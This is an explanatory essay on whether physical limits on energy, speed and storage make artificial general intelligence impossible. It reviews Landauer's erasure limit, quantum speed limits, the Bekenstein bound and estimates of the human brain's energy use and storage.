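# Does general intelligence require infinite energy or infinite storage? An assessment of physical-limit arguments against AGI

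## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a typical human on most cognitive tasks, such as reading, reasoning, planning and learning unfamiliar work. Some critics argue that physical law makes AGI impossible to build. Every computer uses energy and stores its data in matter. The universe supplies limited amounts of both, and these critics hold that general intelligence needs more than it can supply. The strongest version of the claim is that AGI would require infinite energy or infinite storage.

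How much energy and storage a general intelligence needs depends on what "general" means, and people in the field disagree about that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) sets the bar a little higher, at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that into ten equally weighted abilities, including working memory, on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing. The paper specifies that the standard is the abilities of one educated person, not the pooled knowledge of all educated people.

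*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of this kind because, it argues, human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. One can accept this objection to the label and still use human ability as the standard. But the objection does show that "general" can mean either "as broad as a person" or "able to do anything", and a system would need very different resources to meet each definition. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) warns against reading AGI as an all-knowing, all-powerful machine, and reserves that idea for superintelligence.

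Even superintelligence need not mean unlimited ability. The term usually refers to an AI that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, on nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a concrete bar that is very high but finite: the system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

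### Why thinking has a physical cost

A bit, a 0 or a 1, exists only as the state of a physical object, such as the charge in a memory cell or the direction of magnetisation of a patch on a disk. Storing more bits takes more objects, which take up space. Switching them takes energy in any practical machine, and a machine that erases a bit must give off a little heat. Signals between the parts travel no faster than light. So every program needs energy, matter and time to run.

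*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) applies this to any agent that observes the world and acts in it. Such an agent has finite memory, computes at a finite rate and receives information through a channel of finite capacity. Without those three limits, it would need infinite energy and infinite physical extent. The paper concludes that an agent must use a compressed model of the world because it cannot hold a one-to-one copy. It does not conclude that intelligence is impossible.

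The debate confuses infinite amounts with unbounded amounts and with finite amounts that are too large to be physically practical. An infinite amount is more than any finite amount, all at once, like the complete list of whole numbers. An unbounded amount is finite at every moment but has no fixed maximum. A diary is unbounded if its owner can always add a page, though it will never have infinitely many pages. Some finite amounts are still too large to store. A row of 1,000 switches fits on a speck of silicon, but a list of all its possible settings would have 2^1000 entries, or about 10^301, while the observable universe holds only around 10^80 atoms.

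*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the same observation about conversation by lookup table, a store that holds a ready answer for every possible input. If inputs can be of any length, the table needs infinite storage. But even a finite table is physically impossible for any domain large enough to be linguistically interesting, so a critic can make the argument without the word "infinite", but must still assume that general intelligence works like the list of settings. The row of switches can take any of its 2^1000 settings without storing a list of them, and much of the dispute is about whether a mind is more like the switches or the list.

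### The argument in three steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Physics puts a ceiling on the energy, storage and speed available to any machine.
2. General intelligence requires more than the ceiling.
3. So AGI is impossible.

The ceiling, C, is the most of a resource that physics allows, such as the number of bits that fit into a given volume. The requirement, R, is the least of that resource that a task needs, measured in the same units. Step 1 is the premise that C is finite, and Step 2 is the premise that R is greater than C. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

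Nobody of note disputes step 1, including the people who expect the most from AI. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light and the known bounds on the energy, speed and density of computation among the fundamental limits of a superintelligence, which they describe as neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Anders Sandberg, in a survey of "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers on the scale of planets, works through energy supply, waste heat, gravity and signal delay before he sketches any designs. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* assumes there is a ceiling and estimates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more energy-efficient if they approach the minimum heat for erasing bits. Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, puts the limit set by the laws of physics 33 orders of magnitude above the computing of his day. These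 figures differ because Forethought's is for the energy efficiency of chips that erase bits, while Tegmark's is for the most computing that physical law allows. A critic who appeals to a physical ceiling therefore has to say which one.

Step 1 alone implies nothing about AGI. The speed of light caps every vehicle at about 300,000 kilometres per second, while a car on a motorway does about 30 metres per second, ten million times less. Relativity would rule out cars only if a car had to outrun light, and no fact about light shows that it must. Likewise, a limit on bits per cubic centimetre would rule out machines that reason only if they had to exceed it, and the limit alone does not show that they must. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their own list of limits does not easily yield predictions about whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as simulate a full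 human brain.

### Three sizes of requirement

The work, then, falls to step 2, and its defenders have put the requirement at three very different sizes.

In its strongest form, the claim is that intelligence requires infinite resources. Laforte, in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, argues that a superintelligence would have to produce perfectly accurate knowledge without experiments, that this amounts to infinite knowledge, and that infinite knowledge requires infinite computation. He does not extend this argument to AGI. His target is a demanding version of superintelligence, and he expects what he calls "supercharged general intelligence", the equivalent of millions of top experts working around the clock, before long.

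A finite requirement can still be more than the universe can supply. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating systems with human-level cognition is computationally intractable. This means that the resources needed grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem and, on their account, exceed any realistic supply.

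In the most modest version of the claim, AGI requires more than an economy can pay for. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers, a research scientist at the AI institute Ai2, accuses believers in AGI of ignoring "the physical reality of computation" and bases his case on the cost of each further gain. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer behind The Technium, makes a milder claim, predicting that cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other media. Such a constraint could make AGI expensive and rare without ruling it out.

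These versions of the claim need different evidence. If general intelligence requires infinite energy or storage, any finite physical limit rules it out, so the critic doesn't need to calculate the limit. But a single finite system with general intelligence would refute the claim.

A critic who says "beyond the universe" needs an actual lower bound, and that is harder to get than it may appear. The requirement is the cost of the cheapest method that works:

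R = the minimum, over every method m that performs the task, of cost(m).

Showing that one method, such as a lookup table, needs enormous resources proves only that R, the minimum requirement, is no larger than what that method needs. Another method might need a trillionth as much. The critic has to prove a lower bound that holds for all methods, including those nobody has thought of yet, and for the task that AGI actually involves rather than a harder one with a similar name.

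The economic version doesn't carry that burden, because it concerns the methods people have or can foresee. But the limit it relies on changes as budgets grow, chips improve, and programmers find ways to get the same result with less computing. It therefore supports the conclusion that nobody will build AGI at current prices, which is weaker than "impossible" and may be true for ten years and then become false.

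The definition of general intelligence can also settle step 2 without any physics. If a general intelligence is defined as a machine that answers every possible question correctly, the requirement is enormous. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports a definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang in which intelligence is adaptation with limited resources, so a demand for infinite resources contradicts the concept. Wang's definition seems closer to what people mean when they call a person intelligent. It rules out the infinite version of the claim but not the two finite ones, because it does not show that silicon hardware could achieve a human range of ability with a feasible amount of energy and storage.

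Some arguments that AGI is impossible do not depend on energy or storage. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) contends that AGI would require a model of systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. No amount of extra energy or memory would answer that objection, so physical limits have no bearing on it.

### The remark that nothing can be infinite

A short form of the physical argument circulates among AI researchers. It appears in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, adapted from a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell lists arguments he had read in articles or heard at conferences and thinks "hardly merit refutation". One of them begins, "No physical quantity in the universe can be infinite, and that includes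 intelligence", and concludes that concerns about superintelligence are overblown. Russell does not say who made it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons people give for not worrying, reprints the remark from Russell and also declines to answer it, citing its low quality.

The remark refutes only a prediction of infinite intelligence, and better arguments share this fault. Even if intelligence is a quantity that is always finite, finiteness does not prevent it from being far above the human level. A worry about superintelligence requires only a machine somewhere above that level, and a forecast of AGI requires only a machine at about that level.

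Does anybody predict that? Kelly thinks that believers in a superhuman takeover rely on something close to it. On The Technium he lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among their five assumptions, and replies that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite. The vocabulary of the field gives him some cover. "Singularity" is a mathematician's word for a point where a quantity blows up, and one model of self-improving AI does blow up. Suppose capability x grows at a rate proportional to its own square, dx/dt = kx². Starting from x₀, the solution is

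x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t),

which goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(k x₀). This is hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues discuss it as a possible result of AI systems that speed up AI research, call its continuation a strong assumption, and add that in finite natural systems friction usually bends such curves into an S shape far short of the blow-up.

The remark is therefore sound against a literal singularity, but little depends on the literal reading. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) rules out infinite growth and then considers exponential growth, which it treats as the obvious next hypothesis. Exponential growth need not be explosive either, since a savings account at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially but slowly. Its effect depends on its rate and duration, both finite numbers that have to be estimated. The writers most alarmed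 about AI also argue in finite terms. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans. The impossibility of infinity doesn't refute that claim, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

### What hangs on the answer

People who study the dangers of AI use threat models, which describe how a system with certain abilities could cause serious harm. Many of these models assume AGI or something beyond it. If AGI were physically impossible, those models would describe systems that could not exist, and time spent on them would be wasted.

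Some commentators have taken comfort from physics. AIwire (2017) quoted Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, who granted that experts disagree about the danger of AI but predicted that the laws of physics would keep the dystopian forecasts from coming true. He reasoned that superintelligence would require both another 23 years of exponential progress in computing and solutions to three huge problems in AI. This is a claim about whether progress will last long enough, which is much weaker than a claim that the laws of physics rule out superintelligence.

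Russell, quoted by Yampolskiy, compares this kind of reassurance to a bus driver with all of humanity on board who says he is driving toward a cliff as hard as he can, but asks the passengers to trust that "we'll run out of gas before we get there". Whether they should trust him depends on how much gas is left and how far away the cliff is, and we can't learn either from a proof that the tank is finite. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about self-improving machines, arguing that computational limits on self-improvement don't prevent the danger if those limits lie above the level of human capabilities.

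How low a ceiling must be to matter also depends on the threat model. A ceiling slightly above human ability would rule out the models that need a vastly superior mind, but not those that need only large numbers of tireless human-level workers. Despite his own impossibility argument, Laforte expects general intelligence, and he thinks it is enough to upend economies and strain relations between states. He complains that the fixation on superintelligence lets people postpone thinking about general intelligence.

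## What limits does physics set on energy, speed and storage?

Physicists have derived separate limits on the heat a computer gives off, the steps it can take per second and the bits it can hold. The limits on speed and storage are maximums, as step 1 of the argument requires. The limit on heat is a minimum amount per operation, so it is the only one of the three that might also show how much a computation requires, and any claim that general intelligence needs infinite energy has to start there.

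### The heat of erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer asked whether a computer has to give off heat. He modeled a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys, the left one standing for 0 and the right one for 1. The command RESTORE TO ONE must leave the particle in the right valley, wherever it started.

Resetting a bit by moving a particle to the right valley need not use any net energy if the operator knows where the particle is. A particle already on the right can stay there, and a particle on the left can be pushed over the hill and slowed on the way down, which recovers the energy of the push. But a computer resets a bit without first checking its state. It applies the same push in both cases, and Landauer showed that no single push can work without friction. If the motion were reversed, a particle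 starting at rest in the right valley, under the same forces, would have to end up on the left in one case and on the right in the other. Mechanics allows only one outcome. Friction makes the reset easy, but it also produces heat.

The second law of thermodynamics gives the amount, in a derivation that Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, set out in a few lines. An unknown bit has two equally likely states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. After the reset it has one possible state and zero entropy. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least what the bit lost. At temperature T that means heat of at least

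Q = kT ln 2 per erased bit.

At room temperature (300 kelvin), the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. One watt is one joule per second, so a one-watt machine can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second, enough to erase a one-terabyte disk about 40 million times a second. Landauer remarked that this minimum is many orders of magnitude below the heat any practical device gives off.

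Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Landauer called an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs. AND is irreversible because three different pairs of inputs give 0, while NOT is reversible because its output determines its input. People often quote the limit as if it applied to every step of a computation. John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that each logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, but *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd, says this proved false.

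For half a century nobody could measure such small amounts of heat. Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012, using a glass bead two micrometres across as the particle. A laser beam that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second held the bead in water and created two valleys where it could sit. At high laser power, the hill between the valleys was so tall that the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop across by chance. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the laser power until a chance hop took about ten seconds, moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead to the chosen side, and raised the hill again. They computed the heat from the bead's recorded path and averaged it over a few hundred runs for each setting. Bérut and colleagues report that the average heat settled at kT ln 2 as the erasure grew slower.

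At most about 95 per cent of runs ended with the bead in the right valley, because it sometimes escaped while the hill was rising. An erasure that fails 5 per cent of the time has a minimum heat more than a quarter below the full limit, which complicates the comparison with that limit. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014, *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*) describe the earlier work as a test under partial erasure. Their own apparatus tracked a particle and used feedback to steer it as if it sat in two valleys whose shape they could set at will.

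*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), a review, reports another kind of experiment, which tested whether operations that erase no known information are exempt from the limit. Researchers moved charge across a resistor without erasing any known information, and the heat released was well below kT ln 2. If that holds for a single operation, a whole computer might also avoid the limit.

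### Computing without erasing

Landauer rejected the idea that a computer could avoid the heat of erasure by making its operations reversible. An irreversible operation becomes reversible if the machine keeps enough of the input. A Toffoli gate, for example, passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third only when both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and no information is lost. But every such operation leaves extra bits behind. A long program would fill the memory with them, and clearing them would be an erasure, so the machine would only have postponed the heat.

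Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found the way round. His machine works in three stages:

1. It runs the program and records every step on a history tape.
2. It copies the answer onto a blank tape, which loses no information.
3. It runs the program backwards and uses the history to undo each step.

At the end the history tape is blank again, and the machine holds the original input and a copy of the answer. The machine can clear the history without erasing it because it produced the history itself and can reverse each step. Wiping a tape of unknown random bits, by contrast, would release at least the heat set by Landauer's limit. Bennett concluded that a computer could in principle do useful work while giving off much less than kT of heat per step.

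He was candid about the costs. The computation takes about twice as many steps, and a job of ν steps needs room for ν history records. Bennett reduced the storage by cutting the job into n segments and undoing each one before the next begins. Each segment then needs about ν/n records, but the machine must keep a snapshot of its working memory, of size s, at each boundary. The total is roughly

ν/n + ns,

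which is smallest when n = √(ν/s), and comes to 2√(νs). For a job of a trillion steps with a million cells of working memory, that is two billion cells instead of a trillion. Clearing the snapshots as well means running everything twice forward and twice backward. So a reversible computer trades heat for time and memory, and a critic who shows that it saves energy at an absurd cost in storage would have a fair point against any particular design.

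Some erasure remains in practice. Real components make errors, and a machine that corrects them must erase the record of what went wrong. Lloyd puts the energy required at kT ln 2 per erroneous bit, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. A machine with a fixed memory that takes in new data for years must also eventually erase something. In both cases, the energy required for erasure depends on how many bits the machine erases, not on how many steps it takes.

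In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, published more than thirty years after his first paper, Landauer (1994) wrote that most of the initially plausible conjectures about the physical limits of computing had turned out to be wrong, and he listed his own mistakes as well as other people's. That record is probably a reason to be cautious about any new "obvious" minimum for the energy of thought.

### Energy and speed

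A computer takes a step when it passes from one state to another that is clearly different. In quantum mechanics two states are fully distinct, or orthogonal, if a measurement can always tell them apart. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least

t = h/(4E)

to reach a distinct state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Earlier bounds used the spread of the system's energy. A system can have a modest average energy and an enormous spread, so those bounds left open the possibility of unlimited speed at a fixed average energy.

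The proof is short. Any quantum state is a mixture of energy levels E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, with weights p₀, p₁, p₂ that add up to 1. The overlap between the state at the start and the state after time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−2πi Eₙt/h),

and the two states are distinct when S(t) = 0. For any x from zero upwards, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Margolus and Levitin applied this inequality to every term of the sum and obtained

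Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, so are its real and imaginary parts, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. Hence t is at least h/(4E).

The corresponding rate of 4E/h steps per second applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. For a long run through many different states, which is more like a computation, the maximum is half that, 2E/h, or about 3 × 10^33 steps per second for each joule. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change the total rate, because each processor slows down in proportion to its share. If the entire mass of a one-kilogram computer counted as usable energy, E = mc² would give 9 × 10^16 joules, and 4E/h would be 5.4 × 10^50 steps per second.

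Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar figure in the 1960s. His limit, mc²/h, gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram, a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin number. The figures are close despite weaknesses in his reasoning. Bremermann was concerned with the energy needed to communicate a bit, and Lloyd reports that critics faulted him for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time, among other things. The Margolus–Levitin bound has replaced his as the usual reference, though people still cite his limit in arguments about what no computer could ever do.

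*Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all the systems that reach this limit and finds that their states are highly constrained. A system with enough noise to give every possible state some probability can never run at the maximum speed.

The energy E in the bound has to be present in the machine, but the machine doesn't have to use it up. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives the example of an atomic nucleus whose spin flips in a magnetic field. The flip requires energy in the interaction between spin and field, but none of that energy has to turn into heat. A joule held inside a computer can therefore support 3 × 10^33 steps every second for as long as it stays there, while a joule used for erasure at room temperature allows 3.5 × 10^20 erasures in total.

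### Size and storage

Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits the information in a region of space. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. Bekenstein arrived at it by thinking about black holes, whose entropy grows with the area of their surface. Suppose someone lowered into a black hole an object with a great deal of entropy for its size and energy. The object's entropy would disappear from the outside world, and the black hole would grow too little to make up for it. Total entropy would fall, against the second law, so no such object can exist.

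For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, R is about 6.2 centimetres and the bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits. The bound is proportional to the radius, so compressing the kilogram lowers it. If the kilogram collapsed into a black hole, with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, it could hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits. Lloyd gets the same figure from the area of the black hole, as expected, because black holes reach the bound exactly.

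Ordinary matter falls far short of the physical bound on information storage. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. Storing one bit per nucleus would make a very large memory, yet it would use less than one part in 10^17 of what the bound allows. The formula for the bound also doesn't provide a method for storing or retrieving information.

### The ultimate laptop and the universe

In 2000 Lloyd combined these limits in an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its speed is the Margolus–Levitin figure of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He calculated its memory as 2 × 10^31 bits by working out how many states a kilogram's worth of energy could take if all of it turned into radiation inside the litre. He used this method instead of Bekenstein's bound, which overstates the capacity of anything but a black hole.

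This laptop's memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop could get rid of errors only by radiating them through its surface, so it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. A typical bit could flip ten billion times while light crossed the case, so the parts would have to work largely on their own.

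Lloyd also made a more conservative estimate for ordinary matter. If each nucleus stored one bit and each bit underwent about 10^15 operations per second, a kilogram could perform 10^40 operations per second without exploding. But reading even 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years.

Two years later he did the sum for the whole universe. Take the density of matter ρ, multiply by c² to get energy per unit volume, multiply by the volume that light could have crossed since the big bang, roughly (ct)³, and divide by ħ to get operations per second. Multiplying by the age t gives the total so far:

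number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120.

The number of bits that matter and radiation could register is the three-quarter power of this number, or 10^90. If gravity can also store information, Lloyd raises the figure to 10^120, but he warns that a proper calculation needs a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has. His deliberately high estimate is that all the computers built up to then had performed about 10^31 operations.

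These numbers give the phrase "more than the universe can supply" a definite meaning. For example, a row of 400 two-way switches has 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, possible settings, so a list of them all would exceed even the larger estimate of the universe's storage.

These figures are all ceilings, so they bear on step 1 of the argument and leave step 2 open. Landauer's limit does contribute to a requirement. A task that forces a machine to erase N bits needs energy of at least

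E = N kT ln 2,

and for every finite N this is a finite number, usually a tiny one. Infinite energy would take infinitely many erasures. There is, however, one rigorous theorem in which an infinite amount of heat appears.

### A theorem with infinite heat in it

In *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019) studied the heat given off by a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program. They considered random programs, generated by tossing a coin for each bit and keeping only the programs that eventually stop, so a program of ℓ bits occurs with probability proportional to 2^-ℓ. They proved that any physical device running the machine on such inputs must give off an infinite amount of heat on average.

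Yet they also proved that the heat is finite for every single program. For an ideal device that is thermodynamically reversible on these random inputs, the heat of running program x to get output y is

Q(x) = kT ln 2 × [ℓ(x) − K(y)] + a constant,

where ℓ(x) is the length of the program and K(y), the Kolmogorov complexity of y, is the length of the shortest program that produces the same output. The device pays for the bits by which a program is longer than it had to be. If x is already the shortest program, only the constant remains, and the constant is the same for every output, however complicated.

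A quantity can be finite in every case and still have an infinite average. A well-known lottery pays 2 pounds with probability 1/2, 4 pounds with probability 1/4, 8 pounds with probability 1/8, and so on. Every prize is finite, but the average is infinite because each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds one pound to it. Random programs are similar, because very long ones are rare but not rare enough to keep the average finite. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that the same programs have an infinite average length and take an infinite average number of steps.

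So the infinity depends on allowing programs of any length. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a tape of unbounded size is physically unrealistic and treat their results as the limit of a series of ever larger finite machines. If programs are limited to one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, the heat has a limit too. The ideal device gives off at most kT ln 2 for each bit of the program, so at room temperature neither a single run nor the average could exceed 2.3 × 10^-8 joules. A real machine would give off vastly more heat, but the average would no longer be infinite.

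When someone asks a machine to translate a letter or plan a journey, the input is a text of a certain length, and the heat produced depends on that text and on the machine's method. The average over coin-toss programs mostly concerns extremely long gibberish that no one would want to run. To conclude from this theorem that "general intelligence needs infinite energy", a critic would have to show that a general intelligence must handle inputs with the same distribution, and the inputs a typical human handles are nowhere near it.

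The other half of the result, that any output can be produced with bounded heat, gives optimists less support than it may seem to, because in general no program can find the shortest program for a given output. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a second ideal device that avoids this difficulty, since it can produce any output y at bounded heat from the instruction "print y". But whoever writes that instruction must already have y, and the bound doesn't include the earlier work of finding it.

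The energy a machine needs for a task also depends on what information was built into it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider the erasure of a long random string. A general-purpose eraser releases roughly kT ln 2 of heat per bit. A device that swaps this one string with a row of zeros and leaves every other input unchanged is reversible and clears the string without heat, but its builder must put the entire string into the wiring. A claim that some feat of intelligence requires no energy, or a prohibitive amount, therefore needs a statement of what the machine contained at the start.

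### Attempts to price intelligence in joules

A few researchers have tried to derive a minimum energy for intelligent behaviour itself. If they succeeded, they would supply the R that the argument lacks.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a system on a finite list of tasks. Its intelligence I is the sum of its results, each between 0 and 1 and weighted by difficulty. He then assumes that intelligence cannot exceed some constant α times N, the number of irreversible bit operations that the system performs. With Landauer's limit it follows that

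E ≥ kT ln 2 × I/α.

Perrier multiplies this by an overhead factor to account for the energy real hardware wastes moving data. The inequality is correct if the assumption is, so the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption. He defends it by arguing that planning means comparing possible futures, and that a system loses information when it merges those futures or overwrites its memory. Bennett's construction is an obvious difficulty, because it lets a machine compare any number of futures and then reverse the computation. Perrier could reply that α refers only to the erasures a task makes unavoidable, but then someone has to work out how many those are. He concedes that the limits and generality of the approach remain unclear. Even if the formula is right, it gives a finite minimum, because no system can score more than the sum of the weights.

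The sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), separates the hardware that runs a system from the hardware that trains or repairs it. This is sensible because the two can differ greatly in how much energy they waste. The paper still does not establish how many erasures intelligence needs.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, measure learning instead of test scores. They divide the bits of structure a system newly acquires about its environment by the energy it uses. A second measure does the same for the system's control over its surroundings. For a learner that reuses its memory and returns to a steady state, they derive a maximum of 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule, or 3.5 × 10^20 at room temperature.

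The condition about memory is essential because, as Takahashi and Hayashi show, a system supplied with memory that is already blank can copy any amount of information into it while producing arbitrarily little heat. The blank memory is itself a resource, since erasing it took energy. They also stress that the number of bits depends on which features of the environment a benchmark counts, so their figures can be used to compare two systems on the same test but do not measure intelligence in general.

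Their inequality can still give a sense of scale. Suppose a general intelligence had to acquire 10^30 bits of structure, a billion times Lloyd's overestimate of what all the world's computers could store in 2001 (10^21 bits). At the Landauer limit, this would produce 2.9 × 10^9 joules of heat, or 800 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as an American household uses in a month.

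## What does the human brain show about the resources needed?

Nobody has derived the minimum resources for general intelligence from physics, because nobody knows how many bits a mind has to store or erase. An upper limit on that minimum is much easier to find, an asymmetry that Carlsmith (2020) noticed throughout his estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The resources used by any system with general intelligence are an upper limit on the requirement R, and the human brain is such a system.

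The argument has three steps:

1. People solve problems over the whole range that AGI has to cover.
2. They do it with their brains, and a brain is a physical object with a finite supply of energy, storage and speed.
3. So a finite supply is enough for general intelligence at the human level.

Step 1 is true almost by definition, since AGI is AI that matches a typical human. Someone who thinks that a non-physical soul does part of the thinking will deny step 2, but that objection to AGI is unrelated to energy or storage. Strokes, anaesthetics and alcohol all impair reasoning by acting on the brain, which counts against the belief in such a soul without refuting it.

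### Twenty watts for twenty years

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure that Takahashi and Hayashi contrast with the megawatt-hours that go into training large AI models. Twenty years is long enough to raise and educate an adult. Over that time the brain uses

20 W × 24 hours × 365.25 days × 20 years ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours,

or 3.5 MWh, which is 1.3 × 10^10 joules. An American household uses that much electricity in about four months.

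A brain needs a body to work, and an adult body at rest uses roughly 100 watts. Counting the whole body multiplies the total by five, to about 17.5 MWh, which is still less than two years of electricity for the same household.

### How much a brain stores

Estimates of the brain's storage differ by a factor of about a million, mainly because they measure different things. One approach counts synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and multiplies by the number of bits each can hold. Experience changes the strength of a synapse, so the number of distinguishable strengths determines how many bits it can hold.

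Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to count those strengths in brain tissue from rats. They looked for places where one nerve fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have received the same signals over their lifetime, so any difference in size between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength. In 17 such pairs from three animals, the two sizes were nearly identical. The typical spread was 8.3 per cent of the average, while the largest synapses in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. If neighbouring strengths may overlap a little, so that an ideal observer would tell them apart 69 per cent of the time, the number that fit into this range is

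N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26,

and 26 strengths amount to log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, studied the same region of the hippocampus by sorting synapses into non-overlapping size classes. They found 24 classes and a storage capacity of 4.1 to 4.59 bits per synapse. The agreement with the earlier result suggests the arithmetic is sound, but both results rest on a few hundred synapses from one part of a rat's brain. Samavat and colleagues also report a standard error of more than five on their 24 classes.

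*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports estimates of 10^13 to 10^15 synapses in a human brain. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that is about 6 to 590 terabytes. Twenty 30-terabyte hard disks could store the larger amount.

This could be an underestimate. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that the location of a synapse can also store information. If a new synapse could attach to any of 1,000 neighbours, the choice would store about ten more bits. But these estimates assume an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse directly. The brain has to retrieve its memories through noisy signals, and it probably stores much of its information redundantly.

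In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist of the same surname) estimated how much people remember instead of counting the brain's hardware. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes some of his methods. In one, he measured how accurately people recognised pictures they had seen before and calculated how long a random code for each picture would have to be to produce that accuracy, which was around 10 to 14 bits. In another, he estimated how many dictionary words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits per word. All his methods gave totals of around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

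Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar rough estimate for language alone. Their best guess is that an English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. Nearly all of this is word meaning, which they estimate by placing each of 40,000 words in a 300-dimensional space at one bit per dimension. Grammar takes about 700 bits. Over 18 years, the total averages nearly 2,000 bits a day.

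Landauer's figure of 125 megabytes estimates how much people remember, not how much storage a general intelligence needs. He made this distinction in the title of a later paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). He speculated that people recall facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than the facts would fill. The synapse count is a safer basis for an upper limit because it includes whatever machinery does the thinking. That limit is also finite, and hardware with that much storage would fit in a cupboard.

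### How fast a brain computes

Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, estimated for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to match the brain on the tasks people do. He consulted more than 30 experts and did not assume that the brain itself performs such operations.

Carlsmith's preferred method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. If a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each synapse receives between one signal every ten seconds and one signal a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, then the model needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the range he finds plausible. The number of operations per signal is the least certain of these figures, because neuroscientists disagree about how much of what happens inside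 a neuron matters for thinking.

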